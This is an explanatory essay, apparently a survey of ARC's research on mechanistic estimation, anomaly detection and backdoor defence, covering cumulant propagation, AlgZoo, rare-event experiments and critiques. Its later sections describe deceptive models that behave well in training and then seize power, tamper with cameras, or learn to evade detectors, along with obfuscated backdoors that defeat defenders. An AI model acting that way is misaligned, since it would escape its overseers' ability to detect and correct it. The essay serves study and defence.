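In 2025 ARC also adopted a test of whether it had explained a network well enough. An explanation passes if a program can use it to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling would for the same cost. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such an explanation always exists. In the form given in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights θ there is an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

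1. G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. G's average squared error is no larger than the error of 1/ε² random samples.
3. G is mechanistic, which means that it works from the structure of the network and never extrapolates from a sample.

For example, if ε is 0.01, G can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and it must be at least as accurate as an average over 10,000 runs.

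As it stands, π could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and asks G for the average over *x* in a randomly chosen context. In general, π is far too short to list the answer for every context. The second condition then becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

where E_c and E_x are averages over random *c* and *x*, and Var_x is the variance of the output as *x* changes.

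Suppose a circuit with 100 binary inputs outputs 1 on 49% of them, although a simple calculation gives 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that the difference is too large to be chance and must have a cause. Several gates may share inputs, in which case π can include this fact and G can correct its calculation. Or it may be that only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only has to list those ten inputs, and G can check every combination.

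This also shows why ARC doesn't expect to beat sampling every time. If G can check only 512 of the combinations, it has to use an estimate of 50% for the rest. Its squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, which is a modest improvement. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure.

The claim is bold. As Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. The estimate would come from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy.

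### What "mechanistic" forbids

ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's June 2026 account for ARC uses the Liouville function λ to illustrate the rule against extrapolating from a sample. The function is +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors.

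Suppose we want the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, but can check only *m* of them. The two methods add up the same checked values but divide the sum by different numbers.

- Sampling: (sum of the checked values) ÷ *m*
- Mechanistic estimate: (sum of the checked values) ÷ 2³⁰

If we check 1,000 numbers and find that λ is +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480, the sum is 40, and sampling gives an average of 0.04. The mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that λ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 for each number, independently of the others. Under that presumption, we learn nothing about the unchecked numbers from the checked ones, so the estimate moves only from 0 to about 0.00000004.

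If λ behaves like a series of coin tosses, its true average will typically be about 0.00003 away from zero. Sampling 1,000 numbers typically gives an error of about 0.03, so the mechanistic estimate is roughly a thousand times closer. But if λ were +1 for 60% of numbers, sampling would soon give an average close to the true value of 0.2, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until somebody explained why. Mathematicians have proved that λ is +1 about half the time, but nobody has proved that its values are independent. ARC claims only that if they aren't independent, some argument would reveal the connection and correct the estimate.

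The rule lets us choose at random which numbers to check, as long as we don't treat them as representative. It also applies inside a network, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, researchers may not assume that they do so on other inputs. This makes the estimator much harder to build. But ARC hopes it also means a deceptive model could not fool the estimator, because good behaviour on the inputs people have seen never counts as evidence about the rest.

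### Following the averages through a network

ARC's most developed estimator is for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights, then applies a fixed function to every result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The estimator approximates the network's average output when its inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

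Cumulant propagation does this without running any inputs through the network. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order ones are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities vary together. Those of third order and higher are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure departures from it. The method tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K, layer by layer.

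1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each grid of weights, it calculates the new cumulants from the old ones. This needs no approximation beyond leaving out the orders above K.
3. At each ReLU, it replaces the function with a series of polynomials suited to the mean and variance of the number entering it, keeps the first terms, and calculates the cumulants of the result.
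4. At the end, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are its estimates of the average outputs.

A tiny network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, shows where the error comes from. Its first layer computes *a* = 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* and *b* = 0.8*x* − 0.6*y*. Both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. After ReLU, each has an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The next layer subtracts the second result from the first and applies ReLU again. The difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 0.68, and if it followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.33. The true average is 0.28, because the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, which doesn't happen with a bell curve. Including the fourth-order cumulant brings the estimate down to 0.31.

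A neuron in a wide network adds up hundreds of such terms, and sums of many terms are usually close to a bell curve, so the method improves as networks get wider. In a network of width *n*, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√*n*, so the terms left out of the series are small. But a neuron's relation to itself doesn't shrink with width, and the simplest version of the method handles it badly. Wu and colleagues fixed this by tracking the powers of each neuron's value separately and, when K is odd, keeping one extra total. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

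### What holds for random weights

The 2025 results began with a geometry problem about how likely a random arrow is to point at most 90 degrees away from each of several randomly chosen directions. For two perpendicular directions, the probability is 1/4. ARC found a mechanistic method that matches sampling by building a polynomial approximation one direction at a time. ARC then extended the method to random logic formulas and to the permanents of grids filled at random with 1 and −1.

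By 2026, Wilson Wu (not the Gabriel Wu who worked on rare outputs) and colleagues had proofs for random MLPs. For networks of fixed depth and width *n*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². The basic version of cumulant propagation matches this, and a version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes only *n*/ε², a factor of *n* faster. The guarantee holds on average over random weights and only for sufficiently wide networks. The proofs also require polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU, and the speedup applies only when the target error is small.

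They tested the method on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, using K from 1 to 4. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. The results below compare the compact versions with sampling at width 256.

| Hidden layers | Accuracy for the same number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
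| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Sampling's mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so a thousandfold advantage means sampling would need about a thousand times as much computation to reach the same error. Sampling that spreads its inputs evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time. In ARC's current code, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, so the practical advantage is smaller until the software improves.

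Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/*n*)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth can multiply the error by up to 16 when K is 4. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks as the depth grows without limit, or on narrow networks when the required error is very small.

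They also tested the method on rare events. They replaced the last ReLU in a network with four hidden layers with a function that outputs 1 if its input is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error below 30%. When the probabilities were nearly a hundred times smaller, it still did better than every alternative they tried.

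Relative error is the right measure here. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an explainer from outside ARC, gives the example of a lock that opens on only one combination. Somebody who guesses that the chance of opening it is zero has a tiny squared error but has learned nothing about the lock. A method can therefore match sampling in squared error on very rare events just by answering zero, but that answer would be useless for judging whether a model is safe.

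The results for random weights are strong evidence that deduction can beat sampling on something that looks like a neural network. But they don't test ARC's second bet, because random weights contain no learned structure to find. ARC notes that the explanation π might as well be empty in this case.

### What holds for trained weights

ARC has made only limited progress beyond random weights. In 2025 it studied MLPs with one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and only the second is trained. Training can make the higher-order cumulants the most important, so a method that drops them may fail. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial whose coefficients are given by π. It believes a program could learn these coefficients alongside the training. ARC then has to sum an infinite series built from them. A brute-force calculation works if the hidden layer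 is enormous compared with the input, but ARC was still looking for a faster one for less extreme cases.

Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random MLP of width 16. They did this by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the student's weights stop being random.

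The most concrete evidence comes from *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks, which Hilton posted in January 2026. ARC has spent the longest studying the networks that take a short list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

- With 10 parameters and lists of two numbers, the model errs about once in 13,000 lists. Researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions, worked out what the model does in each, and predicted the error rate almost exactly. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. Their explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, which is plausibly as much as training put into the model, so ARC counts the model as fully understood.
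- With 32 parameters and lists of three, the model is right 98.5% of the time. Researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the analysis and roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this model too.
- With 432 parameters and lists of ten, the model is right 95.3% of the time, and ARC has not managed to explain why. Researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 internal neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. They even used the idea to build a better model by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other neurons have dense connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up.

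ARC would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter model a major breakthrough. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk given on 31 August, still described this as a target that "can be surprisingly difficult to achieve".

These models are direct evidence about Christiano's second bet, his hope that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians both found and explained their puzzles by hand, so perhaps gradient descent, which finds the behaviours of neural networks, can also find their explanations. Gradient descent easily found the 432-parameter model's behaviour, but several researchers have so far failed to explain it. They were working largely by hand, though, and Christiano is betting on an automated search that nobody has designed yet. Their failure shows how much that search would have to improve on people, but it doesn't show that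 the search is impossible.

For now, ARC is focusing on random networks. In 2026 it announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random MLPs (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd's contest page, *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". One entrant said he would be more motivated by trained networks, where different techniques should apply. ARC is betting that methods for random weights will be a foundation for trained ones, for example by treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part.

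### Programs scrambled on purpose

ARC wants to watch training because somebody could in principle scramble a finished model's weights beyond analysis. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose obfuscating any circuit through many small random changes that each preserve its behaviour. They use reversible circuits, as ARC does in its conjecture, and their security argument builds on a separate conjecture by Gowers.

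Obfuscation could make explanations hard to find even when they exist. If somebody scrambles a circuit that has a property P for a simple reason, there can still be a short explanation made up of the original circuit, the reason it has P, and a record of every change, which a checker could replay. But if the obfuscation is good, nobody who sees only the scrambled circuit can recover that record.

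Following the training is meant to preserve that record. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, a training program starts from random choices and produces weights. A second program receives the same random choices, follows the training, and produces the explanation in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If explaining a model cost as much as training it, the total cost would double, which the Alignment Research Center calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

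The second program may report things that nobody can verify from the weights. Suppose the training program tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. A program that tracked this search can report that the network is an outlier, but the finished weights contain no pattern that proves it. ARC accepts this because the estimator only has to rely on a program that its own developers wrote.

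This is a reasonable reply to obfuscation, but it would not help with a model whose training nobody watched. Even watching may not be enough, because gradient descent doesn't mark which weight changes add a new fact or method. The second program still has to recognise structure when it appears. In the Alignment Research Center's account, Winer says that good examples in simple settings would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

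Winer uses AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any human games, to suggest what the record might contain. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describes the network completely. But running that program means repeating the whole training, which is too slow for an estimator. He suggests adding a series of longer programs that produce the same network faster, though he calls this part of the agenda half-baked.

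### Facts about the world

ARC allows itself to use samples to learn about a model's real inputs, but not about the model itself. In the simplest case, researchers know that the inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 but don't know its mean. They can estimate the mean from T samples, then calculate the model's average output for that curve. If the model squares its input and the true mean is 1, this method's squared error is about 4/T when T is large, compared with 6/T for running the model on every sample and averaging the outputs.

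The gain comes from knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. For human conversation, Winer suggests using a generative model in place of the bell curve. The approach also assumes that nobody has tampered with the data, though Winer acknowledges that somebody might.

A harder problem is that some of what a model learns has no explanation except that the data were that way. A model might predict a wet street whenever it sees umbrellas. Analyzing its weights can show that it connects the two, but not why the connection holds in the world. An explanation of why the model predicts well has to include such empirical regularities. David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, treats them as one of the main difficulties for ARC's approach in his series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand the objections to its work.

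ARC's response is partly to postpone the problem by first studying purely computational systems, such as a network that plays a board game. If an attempt fails there, researchers cannot blame empirical regularities. Random networks and AlgZoo both allow this clean test. But success on these systems would leave the problem of real data unsolved, and Christiano says one of ARC's most ambitious goals is to separate what a model has learned about its environment from its computational machinery.

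For real models, ARC plans to score how important each thing is to explain, rather than draw a sharp line between what needs explaining and what doesn't. A program with limited computation would then build up the explanation piece by piece. Matolcsi thinks that deciding where to use that computation is crucial for explaining anything interesting, and that it "seems extremely hard, and we don't know how to do it". The difficulty is greatest where safety is at stake. If the score rewards explaining why a model performs well, a plan that the model has never acted on may get almost none of the computation, because it contributes little to performance.

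One ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi's series that the best case for the agenda doesn't depend on the full plan. In the researcher's view, a formal framework for heuristic arguments would quite probably be useful for something if people could convincingly apply it to neural networks. This aim is more modest, but it still requires explanations of trained networks.

### Does one idea of explanation cover everything?

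Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to interpretability from mathematics, made a broader objection in response to ARC's 2024 overview. He thought heuristic arguments were useful but saw no strong evidence that the rest of the agenda should depend on them. He compared ARC's reliance on them to Stephen Wolfram's belief that cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules, will lead to a theory of all physics. Cellular automata may be interesting even if they are the wrong foundation for physics, and the same could be true of heuristic arguments for neural networks.

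Vaintrob saw heuristic arguments as basically a way to decide which parts of a system to treat as independent. He considered this a different problem from deciding which of two interpretations of a network is more correct, or from noticing that a network is behaving unusually, though all three may be related. He asked what independence assumption would describe how an image network handles the random texture of a cat's fur, and said ARC had not offered even a guess. He expected networks to depend on particular features of the world and of learning, which researchers would have to discover one at a time.

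Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC started work on heuristic explanations, and said he could not fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical notion of explanation but was less committed to ARC's more specific proposals, and he thought ARC had focused too much on the most specific ones. He preferred mathematics to the "stories" that interpretability researchers tell about a network's parts, partly because those stories had rarely helped anyone beat simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that by this standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

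They also disagreed about how general the theory has to be. Under its worst-case rule, ARC cannot assume that future models will resemble today's. Vaintrob distinguished making no assumptions from making robust ones. Assuming that some number inside a network is exactly zero is not robust, because the smallest change makes it false, but physicists have built very successful theories on assumptions that survive small changes. He predicted that a theory of networks close to real ones would be more elegant than a theory of every possible network, and would look very different from it.

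The matching sampling principle, which ARC adopted after this exchange, answers part of the objection. Researchers can now compare two explanations without first agreeing on what an explanation is, by measuring the error of each resulting estimate and the compute it requires. But the successes with random MLPs don't address Vaintrob's main point, because the presumption of independence should work best on random weights. The 432-parameter model is a better test, and ARC's researchers made their limited progress on it by working out what individual neurons do, much as Vaintrob would recommend.

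Christiano now describes ARC's work as a specific, falsifiable technical bet. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

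## Would explanations be enough for alignment?

Even if ARC wins both of Christiano's bets, that networks have explanations and that a program can find them without too much computation, somebody would still have to use the explanations to make a model safer. ARC's two main proposals are low probability estimation, which estimates the chance of a failure too rare to observe, and mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags outputs that the usual explanation doesn't account for. Researchers have tried rough versions of both on language models, but without formal explanations.

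### Estimating rare outputs

In their 2024 experiments, Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, including hexadecimal digits, Spanish words, and capital letters after the words "He screamed". The rare event was always that the model ranked one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to roughly 65,000 runs. Plain sampling would usually miss any given one of these tokens in that many runs.

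Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token. They sample promising inputs more often than they would normally occur and then correct for this, so an input sampled a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth as much. The simpler method adjusts each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk, changing one token at a time, and can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

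The remaining two methods don't need an example of the rare output. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other applies ARC's presumption of independence by splitting each recorded internal state into two parts and recombining them as if they were unrelated.

If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *q*, the penalty is

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

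which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4, so the score punishes false reassurance more than false alarm. The table gives the average penalties.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
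| Search, one position at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Recombining states was clearly better than a constant guess, but it was the best method for only one of the 24 combinations of model and input (Spanish words on the one-layer model). The gap between it and the better search method also grew with model size, from 0.33 with one layer to 0.68 with four. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the wrong direction for a method that has to work on much larger networks.

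At best, when both parts contribute equally to the rare output, recombining states reduces the samples needed to detect a one-in-100-million event from 100 million to about 10,000. If only one part contributes, it doesn't reduce them at all. More samples should eventually make up for an uneven split, but when Wu and Hilton used many more, the method improved only up to a point and remained worse than searching. They concluded that the two parts were not independent. In ARC's framework, an argument about how the parts are related would improve the estimate, but this method has no way to use one.

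Search won here because it could often find the inputs it needed. ARC wants a method for failures that no search can find, such as a model that turns dangerous when a hash function gives one particular output, so losing to search is not as bad for ARC as it sounds. However, the experiments are also far from the failures that worry people. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, and the rare output was a single token, which a developer could block. A real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of outputs and actions.

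Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected to part of the 2024 scoring. Search methods often give an estimate of exactly zero, which makes the penalty infinite, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities. Nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu introduced a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets users choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

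They also proposed a new method that draws artificial internal states from a distribution fitted to the model's real ones, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, and makes varied copies of them. It then repeats this with a stricter threshold. If one state in ten passes each of eight thresholds, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. When underestimates and overestimates cost about the same, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates cost much more, recombining states could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people checking for catastrophes may prefer a method that overestimates.

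Both the recombination method and the newer one fit a description to sampled internal states and assume that unseen states are similar. ARC's current rule for mechanistic estimates forbids this, because the sample might not include a deceptive model's treacherous state. ARC's estimator for random networks follows the rule and can estimate rare events, but ARC has not shown that it works on a trained language model. The two sets of experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well the 2026 pipeline would work.

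### Detecting when a model changes its method

MAD has had a harder test on larger models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name like "Bob". The questions covered arithmetic, cities, science and the sentiment of a text.

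A detector could have succeeded just by checking whether a prompt said "Alice", so the researchers used sixteen names of each kind. They gave the detector easy questions with four of the Alice-like names as trusted data, then tested it on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. A good detector had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions but flag the cases where the model used the faulty rule.

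The simplest detectors record the model's activations on the trusted questions. One measures how far a new case's activations are from the average, allowing for normal variation, and another compares them with the most similar recorded activations. A third estimates how much each attention head (a part that moves information between words) affects the answer, and looks for unusual effects. The researchers also tried counting internal features that had never been active on trusted data, and asking the question again in different words.

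Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random faulty-rule case as more anomalous than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the average score over all detectors for each task, with the best detector's score in brackets.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
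| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Modular addition | 0.88 (1.00) | 0.89 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Population of a city | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58), rule not learned |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56), rule not learned |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57), rule not learned |
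| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

No detector worked on every task with both models. Three of Llama's low scores mean little, because on those tasks it never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was nothing to detect. But Llama did learn the faulty rules for population and sentiment, and most detectors still did little better than guessing on those two. The science scores are also hard to interpret, since over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false".

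Averaged over tasks, comparing a case's activations with those of its neighbours scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. A score of 0.85 means that an ordinary case looks more suspicious than an anomalous one 15% of the time. The best detector, which also had access to the test questions but not to labels showing which were anomalous, scored 0.94 and 0.79. Rewording the question was no better than guessing. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be useful where occasional mistakes are acceptable, but would need to improve before being used where the stakes are high.

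The detectors did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it didn't. This is encouraging, because MAD is supposed to catch a model that produces a good-looking answer for a bad reason. But on modular addition, the detectors distinguished the two kinds of prompt very well even though Mistral hardly changed its behaviour in response to the names. They may have been responding to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than to the faulty rule.

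None of these detectors uses one of ARC's formal explanations. They test whether a model's activations are unusual, while ARC wants to test whether an explanation still accounts for the output. A difficult but harmless question might produce unusual activations, and a lie might produce ordinary ones. The detectors' scores therefore neither support nor refute ARC's version of MAD. The detectors that estimate each attention head's effect come closest to ARC's idea, because they measure what contributed to the answer. They did worse overall than those using activations alone, although they sometimes did slightly better than chance where the others failed completely.

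Erik Jenner, who has worked on MAD experimentally with several collaborators, hopes that such tests will provide baselines for theoretical methods if those ever become practical. He acknowledges that an anomalous mechanism has no accepted formal definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. He also warns that the tests may not represent the real danger well, because a model with a planted quirk has already produced its bad behaviour in training, while a deceptively aligned model might behave badly for the first time after its release.

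Jenner would also like researchers to train models against their detectors, to see whether the models learn to behave well or only to evade detection. This matters for ARC because its 2026 pipeline ends by training a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. If the model can lower the estimate without becoming safer, the last step makes the earlier ones useless.

### What a game about backdoors can prove

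Experiments can show that a particular detector fails, but not that every possible detector would. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) therefore studied a mathematical game in which an attacker hides a backdoor in a function. The backdoor makes the function behave differently on a secret input called the trigger.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest yes-or-no function *f* from an agreed class.
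2. Chance selects the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function *f*\* from the class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a probability of 1/2. The defender can examine the whole function and must decide which pair it is.

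The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could design the honest and backdoored functions to be symmetric, and the defender could not tell which was which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on how varied the functions in the class are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible pattern of answers. The best probability of winning is

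max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender is nearly certain to win if the backdoor changes a much smaller fraction of inputs than 1/*d*, and otherwise may do no better than guessing.

In the proof, the defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, about 200,000 of them if ε is one in a million. At that size, at least four samples in five will contain no altered inputs. The defender learns a new function from the sample, uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this many times with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the defender reports a backdoor. This works if 200,000 examples are enough to learn functions in that class accurately.

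Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that if a program can learn a class of functions efficiently, a program can also defend it efficiently. They also found an artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn. But for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, they proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, because an attacker can use obfuscation to hide the backdoor.

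Decision trees show how reading the function can be faster than learning it. A decision tree computes its output by checking the input one binary digit at a time, and the value of each digit determines which one it checks next. If it reaches an output after *k* checks, one in 2ᵏ random inputs follows the same path.

Suppose a backdoor may change at most one in 2⁴⁰ inputs. The honest and backdoored trees must then make at least 40 checks between them on the trigger, because with fewer they would disagree on more inputs than the limit allows. So at least one tree makes 20 or more. If the honest tree has 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing that many checks. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and a defender can detect the trigger by flagging any input that takes 20 or more checks.

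Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it looks at how the function reached its answer, without running the function on any other input. It is the closest anyone has come to proving that ARC's kind of anomaly detection can work. But decision trees are much simpler than neural networks, and each path through a tree already shows why the tree gave its answer.

A similar defence fails for logical formulas. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a program that checks one gate at a time finds nothing unusual. An equivalent version of the formula contains a part that reveals the backdoor because it is true for only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs, where *n* is the number of input digits, but the defender has to rewrite the formula to see this part. Detectors for neural networks could have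 the same weakness if they look for unusual activity in individual parts.

### How far a backdoor resembles deception

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The honest function represents a fully cooperative model, and the backdoored function represents one that cooperates except on certain inputs that are rare in training. The defender can wait for a suspicious input, which is realistic because developers can monitor a deployed model and shut it down or retrain it.

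But in the game, the attacker has to insert a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model's bad behaviour comes from its architecture and training data, and nobody chooses its trigger, which may be anything the model treats as a sign that training is over. The theorem for defenders with unlimited computing power therefore doesn't show that anyone could catch a deceptive model.

The learning strategy is particularly hard to carry over because it relies on a newly trained function giving the honest answer on the trigger. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model the first time, training on the defender's samples could produce another. A mechanistic defence has a better chance, because it might detect the part of the model that decides whether it is in training. That part would give a different result on the trigger than on ordinary training inputs.

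The negative result about circuits doesn't carry over directly either. Gradient descent is unlikely to hide a backdoor with cryptography, although it might produce weights that are hard to read for other reasons. Developers also have a record of the training, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. With the attacker's original secret key, the defender could easily find the trigger. The researchers wanted to study games that give the defender more information about how the function was built. ARC's pipeline follows a model throughout training to use the same kind of information.

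### Normal reasons and new situations

David Matolcsi's 2025 series of posts on ARC's agenda contains the most detailed case against MAD. His main objection builds on a problem Christiano raised in 2022, that the program may flag a harmless event just because it is new. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with nanobots, and the AI saves the diamond by building its own nanobots to destroy them. The trusted data contained no nanobots, so it is hard to see why the program should count this as the diamond staying in place for the usual reason, but count a fake camera image as something different.

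Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. Other ARC researchers thought only stranger events would cause them. He doubted the disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could argue about.

ARC's answer, like Christiano's two-sensor test, depends on whether the sensors agree. Suppose an honest AI locks the door and guards the vault. If half of its actions were removed, the robber might steal the diamond, but every camera would show that it was gone. If the AI had instead faked the picture on every camera, removing half of its actions might leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. A program could look for contradictions like this to flag tampering without also flagging every unfamiliar defence.

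Matolcsi thought this was a clever idea, but he had several doubts about it.

- Researchers can remove actions, or add noise to a model's activations, without any formal explanation. He supported such experiments but didn't see why ARC's theory would be an especially good tool for them.
- An AI with 100 separate actions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets of them, far too many to check. He was less worried about this, because a more efficient search could probably be found.
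- An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras. Removing half of the actions needed to hire them might mean that no tampering happens at all, so the cameras would still agree.
- A robber might also try to fake the cameras while the AI defends them. Removing half of the AI's defences would then produce a contradiction, and the program would flag an honest AI.

ARC had a partial reply about the hired people. Instead of removing actions, the program would remove parts of the explanation, such as the fact that the hired people will tamper with the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. Part of the explanation for an honest success is that gravity stays constant, and he had no idea whether the cameras would still agree if the program removed that fact. He said he might have misunderstood the proposal. ARC had no reply about the robber who fakes the cameras, and acknowledged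 that this was a weakness.

Safe distillation avoids having to define an anomaly, because the program only has to predict when a fast, untrusted model would disagree with a slow, trusted one. Matolcsi accepted that the fast model's calculations should in principle contain enough information to predict this, but doubted that anyone could find it.

In his example, the fast model is a strong chess network, and the slow one is a program that examines every continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the exhaustive search. Matching one quick calculation to a long chain of written reasoning seemed just as hopeless to him. If the models could also search the web, an explanation of why they agree would have to include facts about what is on it.

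The chess example is a worst case, and people may be able to choose a slow model that works more like the fast one. But this would limit the method to models that already have a trusted counterpart with similar reasoning. According to Matolcsi, most of ARC's theoretical work during his time there assumed that a slow but reliable judge was available, so his objection applies to much of that work.

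### Acting for the same reason all along

Explanations may also fail to reveal a deceptive model. Suppose a model always does whatever will gain it the most power. In training this means behaving well, and after release it may mean seizing control. Both actions have the same explanation, so a program that checks whether the model is acting for a new reason could find nothing wrong. Matolcsi adds that the model might already have made small, unnoticed attempts at subversion in training, in which case even seizing control wouldn't be entirely new behavior.

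In his account of MAD, Erik Jenner replies that when the model tries to take over, an important part of the explanation is that it now thinks it can succeed. The model never thought so in training, so this part of the explanation is new. Mark Xu gave a similar answer about a model that plans to wait until day 50.

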